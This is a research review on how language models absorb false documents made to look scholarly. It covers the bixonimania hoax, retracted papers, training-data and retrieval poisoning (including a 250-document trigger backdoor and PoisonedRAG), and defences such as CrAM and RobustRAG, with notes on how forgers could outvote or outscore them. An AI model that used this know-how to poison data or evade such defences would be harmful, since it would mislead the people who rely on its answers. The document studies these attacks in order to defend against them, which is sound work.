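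A disclaimer seems to affect what a model learns only after other training texts have shown that the disclaimer is reliable. In the experiment with random tags, other training texts repeatedly contradicted definitions with the unreliable tag. Slocum and colleagues added no texts that contradicted the labelled documents, so the model could learn both the warning and the claim without getting worse at predicting the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar limit when they skipped the first stage and used "is" and "is not" as tags. The model became better at naming people from the "is" statements, but not at answering other questions about them.

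### Why apparent authority mattered in some experiments

The experiments differ in whether the training texts disagree, what kind of marker they use and how many times they repeat a claim.

| Experiment | Competing texts | Marker | New texts per disputed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, styles | Two contradictory biographies | Writing style | Five for each version |
| Li and colleagues, sources | Two contradictory biographies, with extra evidence about other people | Invented newspaper | One for each version |
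| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Answers that contradict one tag's earlier definitions | Random string | One definition |
| Slocum and colleagues | None among the new documents | Names, institutions and technical language | 40,000 |

The most likely explanation is that the last experiment had no competing claims. When two versions of a claim appear equally often, even a weak preference can determine which one the model favours. But a model can learn a claim thoroughly from 40,000 documents that all make it, whether or not they mention a famous university. Any benefit from the name might show only with fewer documents, perhaps near the 2,000 at which acceptance begins. The credibility test used the full set, so it can't rule this out.

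The kind of marker may also matter. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the model could learn an invented newspaper's record from the surrounding texts. A famous university's name appears in sound papers, advertisements and hoaxes, so it may be a weak sign of whether a text agrees with others. The two experiments' results on style are compatible, since formal style had a small advantage in one and everyday language had a small disadvantage in the other.

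Model size is a less convincing explanation. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than the models that preferred formal style or reliable tags, and both preferences grew with size. The even larger GPT-3 175B learned to follow the more reliable news site. If size were the main difference, Llama should have responded more to authority, not less.

None of these experiments tested references, identifiers or ranking badges one at a time. A researcher could test whether a journal name gives a false paper an advantage by training a model on equal numbers of papers for two contradictory findings, with the journal name only on the papers for one finding. The researcher could run the test with a few papers and again with thousands.

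### Filters that prefer formal prose

Even a model with no preference for scholarly style will learn more claims from scholarly-looking text if its developers train it on more of that text. Developers start with huge collections of web pages and discard most of the poor ones. Many now use a quality filter, a small classifier that scores each page. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, for example, a large model rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and the classifier learned to imitate those ratings. A common rule is to keep pages that score at least 3.

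In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. They scored both versions with three widely available filters. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6. At a threshold of 3, the rewriting let through about 5% to 7% of the pages that would otherwise have failed, depending on the filter.

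The rise occurred in all 26 subject areas tested with the FineWeb-Edu filter. Science pages were already among the highest scoring. A false scientific claim in encyclopaedic prose is therefore more likely to enter the training data than the same claim in a casual post, though most rewritten pages still failed the filter.

Some of the increase may be deserved, since rewriting can make a muddled page clearer and therefore more educational. The filters also learned from a large model that scored generously, rating 100 pages an average of 0.77 points higher than human raters did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose these pages from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

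Filters can also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a filter that learned to favour short texts because its examples of good writing happened to be short. The study also found that filtering helps mainly by removing the worst text, not by finding text that resembles the good examples. A false paper with tidy prose would pass such a filter because it doesn't look like the worst text, even if nothing about it suggests that it is true.

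Text that passes a quality filter may appear in training more than once. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) repeated its filtered Arabic text because too little remained for a training run. The text was repeated ten times when the filter kept the top 10%, and five times when it kept 20%. This was general web text, but repeating a scientific collection would also expose a model to the collection's errors more often. A model could then come to accept more claims from papers than from forums, even if it learned no more from each copy of a paper than from each copy of a forum post.

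### Putting the source before the text

Models usually learn from text that isn't labeled with its source. Some researchers put information about each document before its text during training, a method called metadata conditioning.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes adding each page's web address for most of training, then leaving it out at the end so that the finished model works without addresses. This made training up to 33% faster, though the researchers did not fully understand why. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses on 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) matched one trained without them on 100 billion.

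Quality labels are less consistently useful. In that experiment, quality scores and labels for topic or format didn't noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that detailed quality scores did speed it up, but coarse ones didn't. A journal's quartile badge is also a coarse label, so a model may learn less from it than from the journal's name, although neither experiment used journals.

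Source labels can also do harm. Using artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than those trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt. With longer prompts, they caught up and did better on downstream tasks.

The address may speed up training simply by helping the model predict a page's subject and vocabulary, so faster training doesn't show that the model learns more from reputable sites than from others. But models learned to trust similar markers in the experiments with tags and newspapers, and developers could use an address at the start of a text to teach a model which sources are reliable. This would work best for sites whose pages are of similar quality. On an open repository such as Zenodo, papers from invented journals share an address with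 genuine research, and a model that learned to trust the site would trust both.

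## False papers that reached models, by hoax, error or attack

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers controlled what the models read. Unsound scholarly material has also reached models through the open web, including a hoax about an invented disease, retracted research, and a nonsense phrase that began as a scanning error. Other researchers have planted false documents to measure the damage. These cases show that bad documents can change a model's answers. They are much weaker evidence that a scholarly appearance adds to the effect, because almost nobody tested the same claims without it.

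### A disease invented to test chatbots

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, a disease in which blue light from screens supposedly turns the eyelids pink. She wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into language models. She explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she created a fake researcher at a fake university because she expected such sources to rank highly. Her team wrote two blog posts on Medium, then uploaded two papers to the preprint server Preprints.org.

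| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | The team starts posting about bixonimania on Medium |
| April 2024 | Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT treat the disease as real |
| 26 April 2024 | The first preprint goes online |
| 6 May 2024 | The second preprint goes online |
| 27 November 2024 | A paper in the medical journal *Cureus* cites the hoax |
| 30 March 2026 | *Cureus* retracts that paper |
| April 2026 | *Nature* reports the hoax |
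| 10 April 2026 | Preprints.org withdraws the second preprint (it has also taken down the first) |

Both preprints state that they are fake. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024), reports that a model detected the disease with 92% accuracy, but also states that "this entire paper is made up". One of its references links to a Medium post and ends with the words "Fictional Reference". The second, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and thanks the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for funding it.

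A reader with some scientific knowledge would not have needed these admissions to see that the papers were false. The "blue" light in both papers has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which are mostly green to red. The second paper also reports skin types Q and Z on the Fitzpatrick scale, which has only six types, numbered I to VI.

However, neither abstract mentions that the disease is invented, and the first gives a prevalence of about 1 in 90,000 people. Search tools often pass a model only an abstract or a short extract, and a chatbot that received only the abstract would have got no such disclosure. Nobody has reported which parts of the papers the chatbots received.

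Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* summarises the chatbot answers that *Nature* reported. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. *Bixonimania*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Perplexity also presented the disease as real.

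Some of these answers came from questions that named the disease, and others from questions about blue light and discoloured eyelids. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen, as a patient could also have done.

The hoax also fooled people. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in India. The researchers found severe cases averaged 6.6 hours of screen time and mild ones 3.1. When discussing screens, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cited one of the preprints. *Cureus* retracted the paper 16 months later, after *Nature*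 contacted the journal, according to aicentral.

The preprint's scholarly form probably helped it get cited. A preprint has authors, a title and a DOI, so it fits into a medical paper's reference list much more easily than a blog post does. The false claim also fit the citing paper's finding about screens. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made chatbots more confident that the disease was real. That is plausible, but showing it would require comparing chatbots' answers to the same questions from before and after November 2024.

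### What the hoax proves

Smithsonian magazine dates the answers from Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT to April 2024. The first preprint went online on 26 April, so the chatbots gave those answers either before it appeared or within four days afterwards. The second preprint came too late to influence any of them. If an answer came before 26 April, the preprints can't explain it, and the Medium posts are the likely source.

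The dates also suggest that chatbots found the hoax through web search rather than training. Developers need months to collect text, train a model and release it, so a chatbot that repeats a claim within weeks of its publication almost certainly found it by searching. Osmanovic Thunström, however, describes the hoax as a demonstration of how training data works, and planned it around Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that developers use for training.

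Training could explain some later answers. Both magazines say that chatbots might still have suggested the disease in 2025. By then, newer models could have learned about it. A simple check would be to ask models trained before and after the hoax about the disease, with web search turned off.

Bixonimania was a data void, a topic on which so few documents exist that one or two planted ones dominate the search results. Nobody else had written about it, even to point out that the disease didn't exist, so a search for the word could return only the team's own pages. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models often repeat a poor source when nothing contradicts it.

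*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, examined how much data voids contribute to false answers about politics. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web to influence language models. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They asked each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, which gave 416 answers.

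Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site. Most of those 34 did not endorse the site's claim, although about ten presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". All 34 came from the ten questions about narrow claims, such as details of supposed biological laboratories that mainstream media had not covered, and none from the three questions about claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked.

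This pattern fits data voids better than a general takeover of the models' knowledge. But the evidence is thin, since there were only three broad questions and nearly all the references came from Copilot. The two explanations also overlap, because people who want to spread a false claim can choose a topic that nobody else covers. They can also create one by inventing a word, as Osmanovic Thunström did, so that the page introducing the word is at first the only source on it.

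The bixonimania experiment shows that a few planted pages can lead chatbots to describe a disease that doesn't exist. The team did not publish another invented disease through plain posts alone for comparison, so the experiment can't establish whether the pages worked because the preprints looked scholarly.

### An experiment to separate authority from lack of competition

To separate the two explanations, researchers could invent several dozen diseases and randomly assign each to one of three groups. The first group would have no pages, because a chatbot may invent an answer about any unfamiliar name. Each disease in the second group would have a plain post, and each in the third would have a preprint with the same sentences plus an affiliation, a reference list and a DOI. For some diseases, the search results would also include ordinary medical pages that attribute the symptoms to something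 else.

The researchers would need to give the false page the same position in the results each time, or the preprint might have more influence only because it ranked higher. They could then let the ranking vary in a second test, to see whether scholarly form also helps a page rank. Using a private collection of web pages would keep real patients from coming across the invented diseases.

| Pages the model receives | Result if only the lack of competition matters | Result if scholarly form also matters |
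|---|---|---|
| None about the disease | The model rarely accepts it | The model rarely accepts it |
| Plain post alone | It usually accepts the disease | It accepts the disease less often than with the preprint |
| Preprint alone | It accepts the disease as often as with the post | It accepts the disease more often than with the post |
| Plain post and competing pages | It rarely accepts the disease | It rarely accepts the disease |
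| Preprint and competing pages | It accepts the disease as rarely as with the post | It accepts the disease more often than with the post |

The comparison with competing pages would be more informative. If a model accepts almost anything when it has a single source, it will accept the plain post nearly every time, and the preprint can't do much better. A lack of competing sources may also explain why famous names made no difference in the training experiment by Slocum and colleagues.

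### Retracted papers with genuine credentials

A retracted paper has a real DOI, a real journal and often many citations, and it keeps them after the journal withdraws it. Only the retraction notice shows that readers should stop relying on the paper, and copies made before the retraction don't include the notice.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online (*Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, 2025). Journals had retracted most of the papers, and the rest had drawn serious concerns. The model evaluated each paper 30 times, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Thelwall said in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* that ChatGPT also reported some retracted findings as true.

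The model may have had information about some of these retractions but left it out because the question was about quality. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by asking three models whether papers had been retracted. The models had no web access and were given only each paper's title and abstract. All 161 papers were high-profile cases that journals had retracted before October 2023, early enough for the retractions to appear in the models' training data.

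| Model | Retracted papers it recognised, out of 161 |
|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) |

The models had some information about which papers were retracted. All three identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match. They also rarely labelled sound papers as retracted. When Thelwall gave them titles and abstracts from eight journals, they wrongly reported a retraction 28 times and correctly reported none about 48,800 times, though many other answers were missing or in the wrong format.

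The models reported a retraction for about 15% of the retracted papers and 0.06% of the others, a likelihood ratio of roughly 260. By Bayes' rule, if one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, a model's warning raises the chance that the paper is retracted to about one in five. That is worth a quick check, although Thelwall suggests that readers can safely ignore these warnings. The chance is probably lower for obscure papers, because the models are less likely to have learned about their retractions. A model's statement that a paper has not been retracted has a likelihood ratio of about 0.85, so it provides almost no reassurance.

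In many of the wrong answers, the only reason given was that the title and abstract showed no sign of a retraction. This suggests that the models looked for a notice in the text instead of drawing on their training data. A label in the document helped them far more than a famous scandal in that data. Three papers in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and with the full text, the models recognised them as retracted in eight of nine attempts.

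The models couldn't make up for a missing notice by judging the research. Thelwall asked them whether full papers in the comparison set contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in at least 97% of the papers it judged from each journal, and the other two models did so in 58% to 95%, depending on the journal. Thelwall checked 30 of the papers and found that some of the models' criticisms were wrong or trivial, and only two looked serious.

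Chatbots with web access can look up a retraction, but they don't always do it. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, the researchers asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

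ChatGPT 5 did best, handling all five questions correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Claude did so for seven, and three tools marketed for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none. In the overviews and lists, Copilot included the fewest papers without warning that they had been retracted, at two of the 15, and SciSpace included the most, at eight.

Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the research tools rely on databases that are updated too rarely. If so, a tool that searches only scholarly sources may be worse at spotting a bad paper than one that also finds news about it. The strict scoring counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction. A tool could also do well on the first two questions by failing to find the paper.

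In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 93 retracted papers on stem cells and asked three chatbots which study had reached each paper's conclusion.

| Chatbot | Answers based on a retracted paper | Answers that noted the retraction | Answers with an invented reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

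DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever used a retracted paper, but only because it usually invented a different one. ChatGPT-4o used the most and was also the most likely to warn the user. The questions asked for the retracted study, so a model was right to find it but failed if it didn't warn the user about the retraction. ChatGPT-4o left out the warning in about 28 answers and Grok 3 in about 37. Elsewhere in the paper, Yao and colleagues say that Grok 3 used 53 retracted papers, not 69, which would reduce its failures to about 21.

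All of these studies used papers with genuine credentials, and none tested whether removing the credentials changed the answers. The results therefore don't show that a journal's name or a high citation count made the models overlook the retractions. In Thelwall's 2026 test, the models didn't receive the journal's name. The simplest explanation is that the models lacked the information that the papers had been retracted, or didn't look for it.

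### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

False terms can also spread through papers by accident. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. In a 2025 article for *The Conversation*, Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s. The software that digitised them read across two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other.

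The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" reappeared decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through a translation error. In Persian, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. To find out whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 regularly produced the nonsense phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

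These models had learned a sequence of words, which is different from believing a claim. The phrase came from scholarly text, but a scanning error in any other kind of text could have entered a model just as easily. It may have lasted because few other texts use the words "vegetative electron", so little in the training data would teach a model to continue them differently. Researchers who use a chatbot to write or translate a paper can then put the phrase back into the literature, where it will end up in the training data of later models.

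### False documents planted in training data

Data poisoning means planting false or harmful documents where a model will learn from them or retrieve them. Alber and colleagues (2025) tested this with medical misinformation in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced a small share of a widely used training collection with generated articles and trained their own models on the result. At the smallest dose, they replaced 0.001% of the text, or about 2,000 articles, with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content in the model's answers rose by 4.8%.

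That is a modest effect from a very small amount of poisoned data. More worryingly, Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard tests of medical knowledge. A developer who relied on those tests would not have noticed anything wrong. The models were much smaller than the leading chatbots of late 2026, and the researchers trained them without the later stages that developers use to make answers safer.

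The team also built a screen that checks a model's answers for false medical claims. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The screen extracts the relationships that an answer asserts and flags any that the graph doesn't contain. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The F1 score combines the share of harmful content caught (recall) with the share of flags that were correct (precision):

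F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision works out to about 80%, so roughly one flag in five was a false alarm. The screen doesn't factor in who made a claim or how scholarly it looks, which helps against forged credentials. But it can't distinguish a false claim from a true discovery too recent to be in the graph.

In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked knowledge graphs that software had built from 3.8 million papers. They generated fake abstracts that linked a chosen drug to a chosen disease. For 71.3% of the pairs they tested, adding a single abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates for the disease into the top ten.

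The software in this older experiment counted connections between drugs and diseases and could not judge the abstracts, so the experiment did not test whether a language model believes a paper. Scholarly form mattered only because the graph was built from papers, so a forum post would not have entered it. Publishing in a predatory journal would be one way to get such an abstract into a collection of papers. A graph that experts maintain by hand should be harder to poison, but slower to include new findings.

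Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Alber and colleagues expressed the amount of poison as a share of the training data, which suggests that a larger collection would need more of it, but they studied a different kind of attack.

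Convincing a large model of a false medical claim may take more than 250 false papers. The trigger phrase was absent from the clean text, so the models had not learned any competing response to it. A false claim about vaccines, however, would contradict many accurate documents. Slocum and colleagues usually needed thousands of documents to make their model accept a false claim. An invented disease is more like the trigger phrase, because no other document mentions it.

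Neither of these poisoning studies measured the effect of scholarly form. Alber and colleagues wrote their misinformation as articles but did not compare them with casual posts making the same claims. Souly and colleagues used documents that made no claim that a journal's name could support.

### False documents planted in search results

Poisoning a search collection can change a model's answers at once, without any training. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou and colleagues added five false texts for each question to collections of millions of documents. The models of the time then gave the attackers' chosen answer to about 90% of the questions. The attack worked because the false texts matched the questions closely enough for the search system to find them and the model to treat them as relevant.

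The success rate was already so high without references or journal names that scholarly form could add little. It might still help when accurate documents also match the question closely or when the system filters out unknown websites. A forged paper on a trusted repository could pass a filter that would block the same text on a new website. The advantage would then come from where the paper was stored, even if the model gave no weight to its references or DOI.

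## Defences against false documents in scholarly form

A program can check in a second that a DOI works, but this is a weak defence because a forger can get a working DOI for free. Limiting the influence of each document works better, because a forged paper then gains nothing by looking scholarly. This still fails when planted documents are the only ones on a subject. Confirmation from people the forger doesn't control is the hardest thing to fake, and a model has to look outside the document to find it.

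### Checking markers against registries

A registry check compares a paper's details with outside records. A program follows the DOI, compares the registered title and authors with those on the paper, looks up the references, and searches lists of retracted papers and vetted journals. The two preprints about bixonimania, the invented eyelid disease, are an easy test because they contain many clues that they are fake. One describes a supposed machine-learning method for detecting the disease, and the other describes a supposed clinical trial.

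| Check | Detection preprint | Trial preprint | How a careful forger would pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DOI leads to the paper | Passes | Passes | Post the paper on a preprint server |
| Title and listed authors match the record | Passes | Passes | Enter the same invented names in both places |
| Dates are consistent | Passes | Passes | Don't backdate the paper |
| No retraction or withdrawal | Passed until the server took it down | Passed until 10 April 2026 | Stay undetected |
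| The journal is on a vetted list | No journal to check | No journal to check | Use a preprint server |
| University and funders exist | Fails | Fails | Name real ones |
| References exist | Some fail | Some fail | Cite real papers |

Following the DOI catches neither paper, because Preprints.org registers one for everything it posts. Matching titles and authors doesn't help either, since the uploader supplies both. The record for *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* shows an approval date ten days after the upload, although the server labels the paper as not peer-reviewed. Comparing dates would have flagged nearly all the Zenodo records that Brzozowski and Chung found, but these two papers' dates agree. The one discrepancy a stricter comparison would find is that the trial preprint, *Bixonimania*, credits an "N. Skanesson, MD PhD" with part of the research but doesn't include that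 name in its list of authors.

A retraction check can flag a false paper only after someone has identified it as false. The server withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content" 23 months after posting it. A retraction check would have passed the preprint throughout that time, including in November 2024, when the *Cureus* paper cited it.

Lists of journals don't cover preprints. A system that blocks only blacklisted journals therefore lets both papers through, while one that accepts only vetted journals blocks them along with every sound preprint on arXiv.

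Searching for the institutions works better. Asteria Horizon University doesn't exist, and the detection preprint spells its name two ways. Both papers also name the University of Fellowship of the Ring and the Galactic Triad as funders.

The references include both real and invented papers. Four of the ten in the detection preprint have DOI links, and one of these is a famous 1998 paper on document recognition. A program that stopped at the first real reference would pass the preprint. But the same list includes a 2022 case study of bixonimania, and the trial preprint cites two 2023 papers that name the disease in their titles. Osmanovic Thunström's team first published the word "bixonimania" in March 2024, so none of these three papers can be real. Topaz's team ran a similar check on biomedical papers and got few false alarms.

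Other faults can be found only by reading the text. Besides the admissions and the impossible skin types, the trial preprint contains contradictions. Its abstract divides fifty participants between two groups, but its table lists fifty in each. The paper attributes a 3-point increase in eyelid pinkness to four weeks of blue light, but the exposed group already rated their eyelids 3 points pinker than the control group did at the start of the trial. A model given the full text could notice these problems without a registry. However, the three models in Thelwall's 2026 test reported clear errors in most ordinary papers, so a warning from similar models would be weak evidence that a paper is false.

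A more careful forger would leave out the jokes, name a real university and cite real papers. Their paper would make the same false claim but pass every check in the table until someone exposed it. Passing is therefore weak evidence that a paper is sound, though failing can be strong evidence that it is forged. If 99% of sound papers and 80% of forged ones pass, then by Bayes' rule a paper with an even chance of being sound has a 55% chance after passing and a 5% chance after failing. A system should use registry checks to flag papers and give them almost no credit for passing.

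### Scoring documents for credibility

Some systems score documents and give more weight to those with higher scores. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) introduced credibility-aware generation (CAG), which further trains a model on documents with credibility labels so that it learns to use the labels. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) object that CAG bases its labels on each source's reputation. An obscure source has no reputation to judge by, and a good reputation doesn't guarantee accuracy.

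Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, use credibility scores without retraining the model. They change its attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each word in the context affects the processing of the next. Attention works through many parallel units called heads, of which Llama 3 8B has 1,024. The method has three steps:

1. Another system gives each document a credibility score.
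2. CrAM rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
3. In selected heads, it multiplies the attention on each word by the rescaled score of the word's document, then adjusts the results so that they add up to 1.

The rescaling formula is:

rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The team selected the attention heads using 100 practice questions from each dataset, with one false document per question. They blocked one head at a time from using the false document and measured how far the probability of the document's wrong answer fell. CrAM changes only the heads that lowered this probability most when blocked.

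In the main test, three models answered questions using four Wikipedia passages and one false news-style article that GPT-3.5 had written. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on a trivia dataset.

| Model | Four Wikipedia passages | False article added | CrAM with correct scores | Low-scoring documents deleted, GPT-3.5 scores | CrAM with GPT-3.5 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 7B | 55.3 | 25.0 | 52.9 | 49.5 | 52.1 |
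| Llama 2 13B | 62.5 | 28.0 | 59.9 | 54.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.3 | 36.8 | 64.4 | 57.7 | 62.2 |

With correct scores, CrAM undid nearly all the damage. Stating the same scores in the prompt was much less reliable, raising Llama 3 8B's accuracy by 16.7 points but lowering Llama 2 13B's by 4.9.

Assigning correct scores, however, requires already knowing which document is false. When GPT-3.5 supplied the scores, CrAM was only 1.4 to 4.5 points better across the two datasets than deleting the low-scoring documents, so most of the protection came from the scores. GPT-3.5 also had a fairly easy task, since it only had to tell its own news-style articles from Wikipedia passages. A forged paper with references would be harder to identify.

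A score based on markers can be worse than no defence. Suppose a system gives 10 to any document with a DOI, a reference list and a named journal, and 1 to any other. A search returns four accurate pages from a health service and one forged paper. CrAM would rescale the paper's score to 1 and the pages' scores to 0, so the selected heads would attend to the forgery and to none of the accurate pages. Rescaling also exaggerates small differences. If four documents score 10, 10, 10 and 9, the last is rescaled to 0, just as it would be if it had scored 1.

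Systems that score the text itself can also reward a forger. Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a small model to rate web text from 0.1 to 1. They started with three organisations' ratings of news outlets, damaged some of the articles, and reduced the scores according to how much information survived:

training score = outlet's rating × share of information left

An article from an outlet rated 0.9 scored 0.45 after its numbers were altered and 0.56 after its words were reduced to their stems, which makes prose clumsy but not false. A model trained on these scores can learn to treat clumsy writing as unreliable, and it is also instructed to give more credit to statements backed by statistical data. Both the training and the instructions would favour a polished paper with invented statistics.

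On new text from the same kind of dataset, the model put 84% of items in the right band (low, middle or high) and never confused low with high. On four outside collections of fact-checked claims, its accuracy was 71% to 82%. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform poorly on fake scientific literature, which was rare in its training data.

The method that Hwang and colleagues propose, RA-RAG, judges sources by whether they agree with one another. It asks each source the same factual questions, using only that source's documents, and takes a vote on every answer. It then calculates:

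reliability = answers that match the winning answer / answers given

voting weight = number of sources × reliability − 1

The system repeats the vote with the new weights until they stop changing. With five sources, one that matches the vote's result 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.5, enough to outvote two that match it half the time (1.5 each). To answer a user's question, the system consults only the most reliable sources that have relevant information. In tests with simulated sources, RA-RAG consistently beat both ordinary retrieval and a vote with equal weights.

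Under this method, a badge does not increase a source's weight, and a source that posts one claim a hundred times still has one vote. But every source starts with equal weight, so a forger who controls three of the five wins the first round. If those three always agree with each other and never with the two honest sources, they finish the round with weights of 4, while the honest sources have −1. Later rounds do not change the result. A forger could also build a good record with accurate papers before adding a false one, though that takes far more work than adding a badge.

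*CrEst* (2025) applies a similar idea to single documents. It estimates each document's credibility from how closely its meaning matches that of the others, so planted copies of a false claim would raise each other's scores.

### Limiting the influence of each document

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage and the system then combines the answers. They call this isolate-then-aggregate. The system does not score documents, and a planted passage can spoil only the answer drawn from it, not the answers drawn from other passages.

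For a multiple-choice question about how long swallowed chewing gum stays in the body, a search might return ten passages, including two forged abstracts that give the answer as seven years. Of the eight genuine passages, six support a few days, one repeats the seven-year myth and one gives no answer. If each passage that gives an answer counts as one vote, the correct answer wins by 6 votes to 3. Adding references or journal badges to the forged abstracts would not change this result, because the two abstracts can contribute at most two votes.

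The system can guarantee the winning answer whenever:

honest votes for the winner − honest votes for the runner-up > number of planted passages

| Honest votes for the winner | Honest votes for the runner-up | Worst result with two planted passages | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 6 to 3 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 5 to 5 | No |
| 4 | 3 | 4 to 5 | No |

The guarantee protects the answer that most honest passages support, which may itself be wrong.

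Free-text answers need an extra step, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" have to count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts keywords from the separate answers, keeps those that appear in enough of them, and has the model answer again from the surviving keywords alone. For short answers, the team required a keyword to appear in at least this many:

threshold = 0.2 × number of passages that gave an answer, or 3 if that is smaller

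With ten answers the threshold is 2, so a false keyword shared by two planted abstracts could meet it. An operator who expects two planted passages needs a higher threshold, which will also remove more of the legitimate keywords.

Xiang and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 100 questions about current events, using ten passages from Google Search. With ordinary retrieval, one planted passage cut its accuracy from 69% to 16%. With RobustRAG's keyword method, accuracy under the same attack was 72%. That figure applies to one known attack, but the team also proved that at least 38% of the answers would be correct whatever the planted passage contained. The guarantee weakened with more planted passages and disappeared at five out of ten. Depending on the task and method, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

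A forger can therefore defeat RobustRAG by adding more documents, but not by improving their markers. The PoisonedRAG attack used five false texts per question, enough to fill half the results of a ten-passage search. The texts are easy to generate, so the main obstacle is getting them all near the top of the results.

A newer method, *PRA-RAG* (2026), samples groups of three from the eight passages that a search returns and combines the information from the groups. In its default test, 20% of the passages are planted falsehoods, which rounds down to one of the eight. A random group of three then has a 62.5% chance of containing no false passage. With two false passages, the chance would fall to 36%, so most groups would contain at least one.

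Defences that limit each document's influence also limit the influence of accurate documents. If a system takes a vote across ten passages, and nine repeat a retracted finding while the tenth is the retraction notice, the notice is outvoted 9 to 1. Such a system needs a separate retraction check to remove the finding before the vote.

### When every passage is planted

Voting can't help if no honest passages address the question. Suppose that, before *Nature* exposed the hoax, a search for bixonimania returned three passages from Osmanovic Thunström's team and seven about other eye conditions. A model that read one of those seven should answer "I don't know", and RobustRAG doesn't count such answers. The answer that bixonimania is real then wins by 3 votes to 0. The keyword threshold also drops from 2 to 0.6, so keywords from even one planted passage could pass it. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge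 that a robust answer is possible only when useful honest passages outnumber planted ones.

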